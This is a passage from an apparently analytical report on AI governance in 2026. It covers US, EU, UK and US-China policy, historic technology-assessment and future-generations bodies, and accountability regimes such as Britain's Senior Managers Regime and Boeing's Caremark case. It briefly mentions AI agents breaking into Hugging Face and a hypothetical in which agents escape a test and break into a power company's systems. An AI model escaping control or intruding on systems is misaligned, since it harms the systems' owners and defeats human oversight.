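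The task force has 120 days to report, so its deadline is about 1 February 2027 if the count began with Trump's announcement. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the report will cover the risks of AI, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. If Clayton's staff estimate the harm from both AI and excessive regulation, they will do something that none of the earlier American decisions required. The report will go to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, but Trump chose self-regulation before anyone began writing it. Truman's 1950 review of American objectives also reached him after he had made his decision.

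The Justice Department added its own task force on 5 November to protect American AI from foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). This is ordinary law enforcement and has little to do with whether a company should build or release a model.

### The case for waiting

The case against early regulation is stronger than Trump's talk of winners and losers suggests, because rules can prevent useful products from ever existing. With AI, one of those products might be a cancer treatment. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps probably misused people's data, so the law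 may still have been worthwhile despite the substantial loss.

Early rules can also address the wrong technology. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 sorted AI systems mainly by intended use, such as screening job applicants. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later and had no single intended use, so legislators had to add separate rules for general-purpose models before finishing the law. An American law written in 2023 might have focused on chatbots and failed to cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

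This is the Collingridge dilemma again, and it is a better argument against detailed rules than against all rules. A duty to report serious incidents requires little foresight, costs a careful company little, and gives officials the information they need to write better rules later. Clayton's interest in mandatory reporting suggests that even an administration hostile to regulation can see the value of such a duty.

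Rivalry with China is the hardest objection to American AI rules to answer. If the rules slowed American companies but not Chinese developers, the world might get the same dangerous systems a little later, from a government with less interest in outside scrutiny. But the strength of this objection depends on how long a rule delays a company and how much safer it makes the result. A reporting duty would barely affect the race and a permanent American ban could decide it, but Trump argues as if all such rules were equally dangerous.

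### The European Union's postponement

The EU's AI Act requires developers and users of "high-risk" systems to manage risks, keep records and make sure that people can oversee the systems. These include software for hiring, credit decisions and policing, as well as AI inside products such as medical devices. The duties were due to apply in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI inside products. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed these dates by 16 and 12 months, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

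The Commission's main argument for delay was that companies were supposed to demonstrate compliance by following technical standards, which the European standards bodies had not finished writing. A small manufacturer could have spent heavily on a compliance system and then had to rebuild it once the standards appeared. Several member states had also been slow to choose the authorities that would enforce the law.

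More than 100 civil society groups and trade unions objected in November 2025 to the Commission's wider plans for digital law, including the AI delay, which they saw as a serious loss of protection for people's rights. The AI Act's transitional rules strengthen their objection, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless public authorities use it or its design changes significantly. A company that sells hiring software in November 2027 may therefore avoid the duties for as long as it doesn't change the design significantly, so the 16-month delay could affect job applicants for many years.

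In November 2025, the Commission estimated that its whole package of digital reforms would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, or about €11 for each of the EU's 450 million residents. The AI delay accounts for only part of that saving. If the delay led to unfair rejections for jobs and loans that cost people more than this on average, it would do more harm than good, unless it also brought useful products to market sooner. The Commission published no comparable figure for either effect.

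The EU's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the postponement left them in place. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore had to comply sooner than employers that use AI to sort job applications.

### Britain without a frontier AI bill

Before winning the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no such bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI law and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*.

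British ministers have argued that existing regulators are best placed to control most AI because they understand the places where people use it. A medicines regulator does know more about hospitals than a new AI agency would. But a frontier model can be dangerous during training, before any hospital or bank has bought it, and no existing regulator has general authority over training.

Britain's government is better informed about AI risks than most. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, which gives the government good estimates of some near-term dangers. But the institute depends on companies' cooperation and cannot forbid a launch, even if it finds serious problems.

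British ministers also looked further ahead than most. In January 2025 they cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity by up to 1.5 percentage points a year, which they valued at as much as £47 billion a year on average over a decade. This is a real attempt to measure the benefits, but the figures are upper limits and the gains could be much smaller. The estimate also doesn't show that a bill regulating frontier AI would reduce those gains. A law limited to a few developers might have almost no effect on the offices and hospitals where most of the gains would arise.

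### A channel between Washington and Beijing

After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue. Axios described the agreement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. The two governments used different names for the dialogue, which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

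A channel of this kind could be very useful in the first hours of a crisis. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's systems. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US military, and a quick, credible explanation could stop them from retaliating. But the channel only helps if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

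An incident channel does not limit what either country builds, but the dialogue could eventually deal with longer-term questions. Trump's willingness to hold it weakens the claim that cooperation with China is hopeless. That willingness is also hard to reconcile with his prediction four days later that there would be one winner and one loser.

### What governments estimated before deciding

| Decision | Main reason given | Longest period with a number attached | Published estimate |
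|---|---|---|---|
| US relies on voluntary measures | Growth and rivalry with China | None | None with the June order or the accord |
| EU postpones high-risk duties | Standards were not ready | To 2029 | Administrative savings; no comparable figure for harm |
| Britain introduces no frontier bill | Existing regulators can handle most uses | A decade | Gains from AI in general; none for the effect of a bill |
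| US and China set up a channel | Managing AI incidents and risks | None | None announced |

None of these governments appears to have published an estimate of both the long-term harms and benefits before it decided, though the EU and Britain each estimated one or the other. All the governments identified some effects, which is the first part of the five-part test. The British human rights committee came closest to arguing for the people affected, but it can only make recommendations.

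Under American law, an agency that wants to issue a major regulation normally has to publish an analysis of its costs and benefits, using the discount rates in Circular A-4. A president who signs a voluntary accord or decides against a rule does not have to publish one. This gives restraint an advantage unrelated to its merits. The White House could easily correct this by applying the same analysis to the most important proposals it rejects.

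### Congress after the warnings

Congress has responded to the warnings from AI companies' staff with many proposals but has passed no law. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill in mid-September, days after Jacob Coxon's warning. Amodei had just published his essay and several companies had admitted to hacking incidents, so it's hard to tell how much the employees contributed to the senators' push. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation.

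Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined AI and data centres, so the result doesn't show how many voters feared losing control of AI and how many were angry about electricity bills. The Senate found it easier to act on electricity bills. On 9 November it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on construction permits that would also protect electricity customers from some of the costs of data centres. Voters can see those costs every month, so this protection addresses a harm they already feel rather than a future one.

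Some Republicans may be willing to go further. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, wants a special Senate committee on AI, but Cruz thinks taking the subject away from existing committees makes no sense. Trump can also veto whatever the new Congress passes.

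WPXI reports in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* that by early December the leading proposals included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports. Legislators had not agreed on which to adopt, or on whether a federal law should override state rules.

Bernie Sanders went furthest that week, in a Senate speech about ten days after the Axios report on worried staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. He called AI a national emergency and said he would revive his bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Under the bill, developers of advanced AI would also have to stop work until a new federal department had set safety requirements, and executives who broke the law could go to prison for decades, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

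Of these proposals, the ban most directly addresses the distant future. Sanders accepts that AI has value in science and healthcare. But a permanent ban would give up any benefits that only superintelligence could provide, and he has not estimated them. The ban would also remain in force if researchers learned to control such systems, unless a later Congress repealed it. A ban that expired after a few years unless Congress renewed it would force legislators to look at the evidence again.

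In the Senate's last major effort on AI, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine closed forums in 2023. His working group later recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards for it. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) criticize the Senate for never releasing a comprehensive record of the discussions, and call for public hearings when the new Congress meets in January. Senators could still hear evidence about security flaws in private, where executives may speak more freely, and publish the estimates and arguments behind their decisions.

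## Public bodies created to look ahead

From the early 1970s until 1995, Congress employed its own experts on the effects of new technology. Finland, Wales and Hungary have tried other kinds of long-term adviser, and there are now advisory bodies for AI. Most of these bodies can inform decision-makers but can't block their decisions.

### The US Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s, members of Congress complained that they had to take scientific projects largely on trust. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, Senator Edward Bartlett objected that committees often took advice from the same scientists who had devised a programme and would spend the money. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects for the people who must decide about it. The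 law required OTA to cover benefits as well as harms.

A study went through six steps, most of which appear in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*:

1. The chair of a congressional committee asked for a study, often together with the committee's senior minority member.
2. OTA staff checked that they had the resources, that they could provide useful information, and that interest was broad and bipartisan.
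3. The Technology Assessment Board decided whether to go ahead. It had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties.
4. A project team did the research, with help from contractors, workshops and an advisory panel of experts and interested groups.
5. Staff and outside experts reviewed the draft.
6. The director approved the report and sent it to the board, which reviewed all major studies before release.

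The Office of Technology Assessment normally described several options without recommending one, so legislators on both sides of a dispute could use the same report. It cost $21.3 million in its last full year, and over its lifetime it produced about 750 publications, from full assessments to workshop proceedings.

One of those publications helped change what Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, would pay for. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a common cause of pneumonia. Medicare did not cover preventive care, and sales were slow. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) calculated that the vaccine was good value for money. Banta and Behney (2009) recall in *Office of Technology Assessment health program* that one manufacturer, Merck Sharp and Dohme, put the report in a special cover and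 took it to every congressional office. Congress changed the law, and coverage began in 1981. In a 1984 report, OTA confirmed that Congress had referred to the study in its deliberations.

Banta and Behney ran the health programme, so they had reason to remember its successes. In 1981 OTA found that the influenza vaccine was also good value, but Medicare did not cover it until 1993. Congress took two years to act in one case and twelve in the other, although OTA had produced the same kind of evidence for both. A good study was apparently not enough without somebody to press for action, but the flu vaccine was also a larger commitment because people need it every year.

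### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of both chambers in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for Congress's own budget, said that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had done a good job but that other agencies could do the same work. Cutting OTA saved only about 1.4 cents of every $1,000 the federal government spent, but legislators who wanted to cut other programmes had a reason to cut Congress's own spending first.

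OTA's critics also thought it was slow. Studies could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chair of the House science committee, said that reports often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. Such delays are a serious fault in advice on a particular bill, but they matter less for effects that last decades. OTA reissued its 1975 report on oil tanker safety in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez spill, though if people still needed the report 15 years later, they may not have done enough with it the first time.

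The most damaging charge against OTA was political bias. In 1984 it published a sceptical study of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality control but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the plan. Three reviewers defended the study, though Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence too. The United States never built the shield Reagan described, so the sceptics were right about the technology. Some Republicans nevertheless continued to distrust OTA.

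Legislators from both parties who served on the board of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) lobbied their colleagues and proposed amendments to keep the agency running, according to OTA's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996). Amo Houghton, the Republican who chaired the board, wanted to move OTA's work to the Congressional Research Service with about a third less money, but the plan failed. Only 31 legislators had ever served on the board, so most of Congress had little personal experience with OTA.

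Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the agency by funding it. In 2019 the House voted to give OTA $6 million, but the final budget included no money for it. Part of OTA's work has moved to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. The office then set up a larger science team, with plans for up to 140 analysts.

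### Finland's Committee for the Future

In 1993, during a severe recession, Finland's parliament set up the Committee for the Future, whose members are legislators. It made the committee permanent in 2000. Once in each four-year term, the government sends parliament a report on the country's long-term future. The committee hears experts and drafts parliament's reply. Parliament can include requests for action, and the government must later report on what it has done about them. The committee also studies subjects of its own choosing and the effects of new technology.

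Because of this exchange, ministers can't publish a report and then forget about it. The committee also gives many politicians practice thinking about the long term. About one in 12 Finnish members of parliament sits on it at any time, while about one in 45 members of Congress sat on OTA's board.

However, the committee does not normally prepare legislation and has no control over the budget, so a minister can discuss 2040 with it and still defend a short-sighted budget. The committee seems unlikely to get much more power soon, since the idea had little support in the 2018 survey of Finnish policymakers. Its members may use what they learn if they later become ministers, but nobody has reliably measured how often this changes a decision.

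### The Welsh commissioner

Wales gives public bodies a legal duty to consider future generations and appoints a commissioner to remind them of it. Under the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, councils, health boards and the Welsh Government itself must set objectives for economic, social, environmental and cultural well-being, and take all reasonable steps to meet them. They must also balance present needs against those of future generations. Under official guidance, they should look at least ten years ahead.

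The Future Generations Commissioner, whose office costs roughly £2 million a year, can review a public body's conduct and make recommendations. The body must follow them unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way of meeting its objectives, so the commissioner can demand an explanation but can't veto its decisions.

The best-known test came in June 2019, when First Minister Mark Drakeford rejected a plan for a new stretch of the M4 motorway around Newport. The road would have cost about £1.4 billion and crossed the Gwent Levels, an area of protected wetland. Sophie Howe, then the commissioner, had argued against it. The inspector who ran the public inquiry had recommended building it, partly because drivers and businesses were losing a lot of time to traffic jams on the existing road.

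Drakeford said that the Welsh Government could not justify the cost, and that he would have refused even if it had the money, because he gave more weight to the environmental damage than the inspector did. Howe's arguments may well have influenced him, but a leader short of money might have cancelled the road even without a commissioner. The inspector had also considered the 2015 Act and concluded that the road was consistent with it, so the Act did not settle the question.

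Wales has better evidence than most countries on whether the duty changes everyday conduct, because an independent Auditor General must examine each public body at least once in every reporting period, which lasts about five years. The Auditor General's report *No time to lose* (2025) found that the Act was influencing how bodies planned, but that some gave it little or no explicit consideration. The Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, concluded that "the Act is not driving the system-wide change that was intended", according to Audit Wales.

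The commissioner's office is more positive. In the *Future Generations Report 2025*, the current Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, Derek Walker, credits the Act with helping to bring about significant change, including ambitious transport policies. The auditor's judgment deserves more weight, since he did not have to defend the record of his own office. Walker's report also criticises cuts to funding for preventive health measures, calling them "an act of collective self-sabotage", according to BBC News' *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*. Prevention is one of the working methods that the Act prescribes, so the cuts are a failure where the law should have had most effect.

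### Hungary's ombudsman

Hungary created a stronger office, the Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations, and its parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, as the first commissioner in 2008. *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact* (Tóth Ambrusné, 2010) describes his powers as strong and very specific. He could investigate complaints, comment on draft laws, call on polluters to stop and take part in court cases over environmental permits. He could make a harmful project slower and more expensive, though he did not have a full veto.

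The office lost its independence after less than four years. Viktor Orbán's government had won a two-thirds majority in parliament in 2010, which let it write a new constitution. From January 2012, a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights replaced the separate commissioners, and Fülöp became a deputy. *The Role of the Ombudsman*, by the Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, reports that he resigned that year. His former office soon had only four staff.

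Parliament still elects a deputy. FDSD, a British sustainability charity, explains that the commissioner and deputy can give opinions on draft laws and handle petitions, which can lead to a review by the Constitutional Court. But the deputy now works under a commissioner with many other responsibilities. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group, writes that the governing majority weakened the independence of institutions that protect fundamental rights, including the commissioner's office.

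Fülöp's powers probably weren't the main reason for the change, though they may have made him enemies. The same reform ended the separate commissioners for privacy and minority rights, whose work didn't involve power stations or factories. The EU's highest court ruled in 2014 that Hungary had broken EU law by ending the privacy commissioner's term early. Debisso and Szabó (2021) consider the Welsh commissioner's office fairly similar to the Hungarian one, yet the Welsh office has kept its independence. Even a well-designed office can be removed by a government that wants fewer checks on its power.

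### Advisers on AI

Britain's AI Security Institute has technical skills that few legislatures can match. It grew out of a taskforce to which the government gave £100 million in 2023. Companies sometimes let the institute's staff test models with the usual safeguards switched off. The institute can publish its results but has no power to block a launch. In May 2024 it published tests of five models without naming them, so customers couldn't tell whose safeguards were weak. Later that year the institute and its American counterpart published results for named models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

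OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes. These are useful improvements to products that OpenAI had already decided to sell. There is no public evidence that a company has cancelled a model because of the institute's findings, though a company might not want to publicize such a decision.

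The institute's agenda also depends on ministers. It began as the AI Safety Institute, but in February 2025 the government renamed it and said it would focus on crime and national security, not bias or freedom of speech. An adviser can keep its funding by studying what ministers already worry about, but is then less likely to warn them about anything else.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, an advisory body with 40 members. The United Nations in India's *AI explained* describes its role as scientific rather than regulatory. The panel reviews existing research on non-military AI. It has no right to inspect a company's unreleased models or internal documents, and it can't stop a release.

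The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (United Nations, 2026). The report's subjects range from security to jobs, education, culture and child safety (Global Issues, *‘The science is here’*, 2026). At the launch, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said, "We can no longer say we did not know." The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

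The panel's work may make it harder for governments to claim ignorance, but none of them has to respond to it. In February 2026 the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, voted against appointing the panel's members. The UN could copy part of the Finnish system by asking each government to state, before the next Global Dialogue, which findings it accepts and what it will do about them. Governments could refuse, but they would have to do so publicly.

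The British institute can test unreleased models but mostly studies dangers that could appear soon after release. The UN panel can consider slow effects on work or education but relies only on evidence that others provide. A company's private data on how customers replace staff with AI could be very useful for estimating those slow effects, but neither body can demand it.

Even technology assessment usually has a short horizon. The United Nations' *Technology foresight and technology assessment for sustainable development* (2025) gives three to five years as the typical horizon for assessing a particular technology's short-term consequences. Studies that look decades ahead are usually called foresight, and they are often done mainly for the ministries that fund research. As a result, regulators may get only the short-term studies, while the long-term ones go to people with little power to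 restrict a product.

### Whether power shortens a body's life

| Body | Years | Size | Strongest power | Best evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment | 1972–1995 | $21.3 million in its last full year | Its board could subpoena witnesses and documents | Medicare covered a vaccine after a favourable study |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Since 1993 | 17 legislators and a small staff | Drafts parliament's reply to the government | Regular replies; no clear case of a changed decision |
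| Welsh commissioner | Since 2016 | Roughly £2 million a year | Public bodies must follow its advice or justify another course | Argued against the M4 road, which ministers rejected |
| Hungary's ombudsman | Independent 2008–2011; a deputy since 2012 | Four staff soon after the merger | Could take part in court cases | Limited influence on legislation |
| UK AI Security Institute | Since 2023 | £100 million at the start | Tests models that companies choose to share | OpenAI fixed some weaknesses |
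| UN scientific panel | Since 2025 | 40 experts | Publishes assessments | Too early to judge |

These cases could suggest that advisers keep their jobs because leaders can ignore them, and that anyone who can block a decision soon loses the job. Israel fits this pattern better than any country in the table. In 2001 its parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations who could ask for time to comment on a bill. Near the end of a session, that delay could prevent the bill from passing. Parliament did not replace him when his term ended in 2006, and it later abolished the post. Some members thought the office cost too much and interfered in their work.

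OTA doesn't fit the pattern, because Congress closed it even though it had no veto. Legislators also didn't always ignore it. For example, when OTA found that cholesterol screening for older people was poor value, Medicare did not cover the screening. Purely advisory bodies can also last a long time and produce practical work. Germany's parliament has had an Office of Technology Assessment since 1990, and the office has studied subjects from teleworking to deepfakes.

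The FDA has had the power to keep unsafe new drugs off the American market since 1938. Congress gave it more power in 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Drug companies often complain about delays, but they also benefit when patients trust approved medicines. Unlike a commissioner for future generations, the FDA protects people who are alive to vote and complain.

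A public body's survival therefore seems to depend more on who would miss it and who controls its budget than on whether it has a veto. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) needed Congress, which it advised, to vote for its funding every year, and most members hardly knew it. A government that wants a long-term adviser on AI to last could guarantee its funding for longer than one parliament and give it a job that people notice, such as investigating serious accidents. These protections would help in Wales or the United States, but they would not have protected Hungary's body from a government that could rewrite the constitution.

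### How little the evidence proves

Most claims about these bodies' influence come from people who worked for them or supported them. In a farewell tribute to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), Houghton said that its studies between 1985 and 1990 had made clear that the collapse of centrally planned economies was inevitable. If so, OTA foresaw the collapse much better than most governments and intelligence agencies did. An internal OTA document describes how staff assessed the quality of their own policy analysis by reviewing 18 reports and asking current and former congressional staff for their opinions. Such opinions can show that readers found a report useful, but not what they would have done without it.

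James Ancell, who used to run foresight at Britain's Cabinet Office, told Hashemi in *How to get government to think long-term* that his team graded all its work. A report got a D if nobody read it and an A if it led to some action, even one as small as calling a meeting. At presentations to as many as 900 people, the team asked everyone to type what they would do next, and the answers could earn an A immediately. Ancell acknowledged that countless other factors contribute to any decision, so the team was trying to produce "a convincing narrative that our work mattered". The grades would mean more if the team checked six months later whether people had done what they typed.

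A legislature could run a much better test. Suppose an agency like OTA, which started about 20 projects a year, received 40 good requests a year and chose 20 by lottery. After five years, researchers could compare 100 proposals that received a full assessment with 100 that did not. If assessments raised the share of proposals that legislators substantially changed from 30% to 50%, they would have slightly more than an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The agency would have to exempt urgent requests from the lottery, and outside experts would still need to judge whether the changes made the laws better.

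## Making decision-makers answer for their choices

Leaders can ignore good advice with few consequences unless someone will later ask them to explain why. Psychologists call the expectation of having to explain oneself "accountability". Over decades of studies, they have found that it often improves judgment but can also make people defensive or too eager to please.

### When accountability improves judgment

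*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments on accountability. People were most likely to think carefully and criticise their own reasoning if they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to justify it to an audience whose views they didn't know. It also helped if the audience was well informed, wanted an accurate answer, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared about how people had reached their decision.

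People who knew what their audience wanted to hear tended to say it. Those who had already committed to a choice mostly looked for arguments to defend it, and a chief executive who announces a launch date before meeting the safety committee is in the same position.

*Do the Right Thing* tested how accountability affected staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Being accountable sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to over more accurate information. An AI executive who answers mainly to investors could do the same with a safety report.

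What people have to answer for also matters. Under process accountability, they must justify how they reached a decision, while under outcome accountability, they are judged on how it turned out. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) gave students bad news about an investment and asked how much more money to put into it. Students who expected to be judged on their reasoning were less inclined to keep funding the failing investment than those who expected to be judged on results.

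In a ten-month forecasting tournament, researchers randomly assigned more than 1,000 participants to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning, or both. People who answered for accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered only for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But people who answered for their reasoning were better at sharing knowledge that helped others.

The forecasters found out within months whether they were right. An executive who releases an AI model in 2027 can't learn from its effects in 2047, so where distant effects are concerned, her critics can judge only how she made the decision. She can still make short-range forecasts, such as the number of security incidents in the first six months, and others can score them while she is in the job.

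### A named person in charge

After the financial crisis of 2008, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making". Britain responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016 and works like this:

1. A bank gives each important area of its business to one senior manager and describes her duties in writing.
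2. A regulator must approve her for the post.
3. She must take reasonable steps to keep her area under control.
4. If something goes badly wrong there, a regulator can investigate her personally, and can fine or ban her.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, surveyed the firms it regulates for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). Of the senior managers who responded, 94% said that the regime had improved behaviour. Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered less than 10% of about 1,500 firms. The sample of 120 firms is large enough if those firms are typical and answered honestly. Honesty is the bigger worry, since a regulator was asking firms about its own rules, and the PRA itself advises caution.

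In a separate survey, the Banking Standards Board asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This improvement is more believable, although the set of employees surveyed also changed over those years.

Regulators have rarely punished anyone under the regime. Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* counted 64 investigations by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the other main regulator, and one enforcement action. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* later counted two enforcement actions. Hickman (2023), in *Reforming Bank Culture*, thinks the regime is sound in principle but is being wasted by weak enforcement. She also says there may be few cases because the regime has prevented misconduct. Either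 explanation would lead to few cases, so the number of cases can't show which is right.

In 2018 the bank TSB made a decision that closely resembles releasing an AI model. It moved its customers to a new computer system before the system was ready, and many lost access to their accounts. Carlos Abarca, the bank's technology chief, had relied too much on a supplier's assurance that it was prepared. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620, according to Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action*. The fines on TSB came to £48.5 million, almost 600 times as much, but the regulator still held Abarca personally responsible for overseeing the supplier.

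The regime seems to have made bankers more cautious. Pinsent Masons' *Six months on, Senior Managers Regime has increased interest in individual accountability* (2016) reported that staff were acting more defensively and that banks saw less interest in senior posts, though Hickman found that the fear of losing good candidates had not come true. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* described a trade association's survey of 60 senior managers, which found that banks had become more careful about risk. Neither source shows how many of the risks banks avoided were worth taking.

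British ministers and regulators are now loosening the rules for approving senior managers, though managers would remain personally responsible. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) gives banks more time to get approval for a temporary replacement, and the PRA plans to require advance approval for fewer posts. A July 2026 bill would let regulators accept notice of some appointments instead of approving them in advance, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

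AI companies face no equivalent rules. Anthropic names the two people who sign off its riskiest decisions, but no AI regulator approves them or can ban them for carelessness. A legislature could copy the British rules fairly cheaply, because there are only a few frontier AI companies. The rules would work best for harms that appear within a few years, while the named person is still easy to question.

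### Directors and the Boeing 737 MAX

Directors of American companies already have a legal duty to oversee serious risks. Under Delaware law, they can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's main risks to the board, or if they knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf, alleging that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board had no regular way of hearing about it. In September 2021 Judge Morgan Zurn let the main claims against the directors go ahead. *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) describes this as one of several recent cases in which Delaware judges held that independent directors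 might be liable after a product safety disaster. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, and the case never went to trial.

The directors settled two months later for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021) puts the cost of the crashes to the company at more than $20 billion, so the settlement recovered at most about 1.2% of that cost, before deducting up to $29.7 million in legal fees. Carrier Management (2021) reports that the directors admitted no wrongdoing.

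Boeing also agreed to separate the posts of chair and chief executive, publish a yearly safety report, and create an ombudsperson for employees who certify aircraft on the government's behalf. These reforms may have been worth more than the money, but they did not prevent a panel from blowing out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, less than two years after a judge approved the settlement.

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so the Caremark duty applies to their directors. Both boards receive safety reports, which makes it hard to argue that they have no reporting system. A shareholder would have a better case if directors had read about a dangerous escape and done nothing. The duty therefore discourages a board from deliberately staying ignorant. It does much less to protect the public, because a successful claim compensates the company, and shareholders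 have little reason to sue until a disaster has reduced the value of their shares.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

When Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, he cited bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues think he left out the parts that make it work. A bank can't stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it. The supervisor can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator with a desk in the building and permission to publish has none of these powers.

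The best evidence that who pays auditors affects what they report comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 factories. For about half, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people check some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard, and the factories went on to pollute less.

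The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the source of payment. Measuring chimney smoke is also much easier than judging an AI model. Still, the experiment is a strong reason not to let AI companies choose and pay their own assessors. Rosenbacke and colleagues instead propose a shared fund run by an independent body.

In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues could find no AI company that had named anyone outside the company who could block its decisions. OpenAI signed up its four assessors the next month. Even if the assessors had the full access that critics wanted for them, the company could still release a model over their objections.

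State governments have also taken up independent audits, through Illinois's SB 315 and a registry of auditors in California. A registry can keep out unqualified firms, but a developer that chooses and pays its own registered auditor can still favour a lenient one, as it can under the White House Accord.

The power to intervene is also useless if nobody is willing to use it. The Swiss regulator FINMA had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years, but never took the most drastic step available before the bank collapsed in 2023. A supervisor at an AI company would face similar pressure, since stopping a launch could cost billions of dollars and the danger might turn out to be imaginary.

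### Staff who report dangers

Employees often know about a problem before auditors do. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Among the cases where they could identify who revealed the fraud, employees had exposed 17%, more than auditors had. Most of the employees who were publicly named said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed. Employees exposed a much larger share of frauds in health care, where they can receive part of the money the government recovers.

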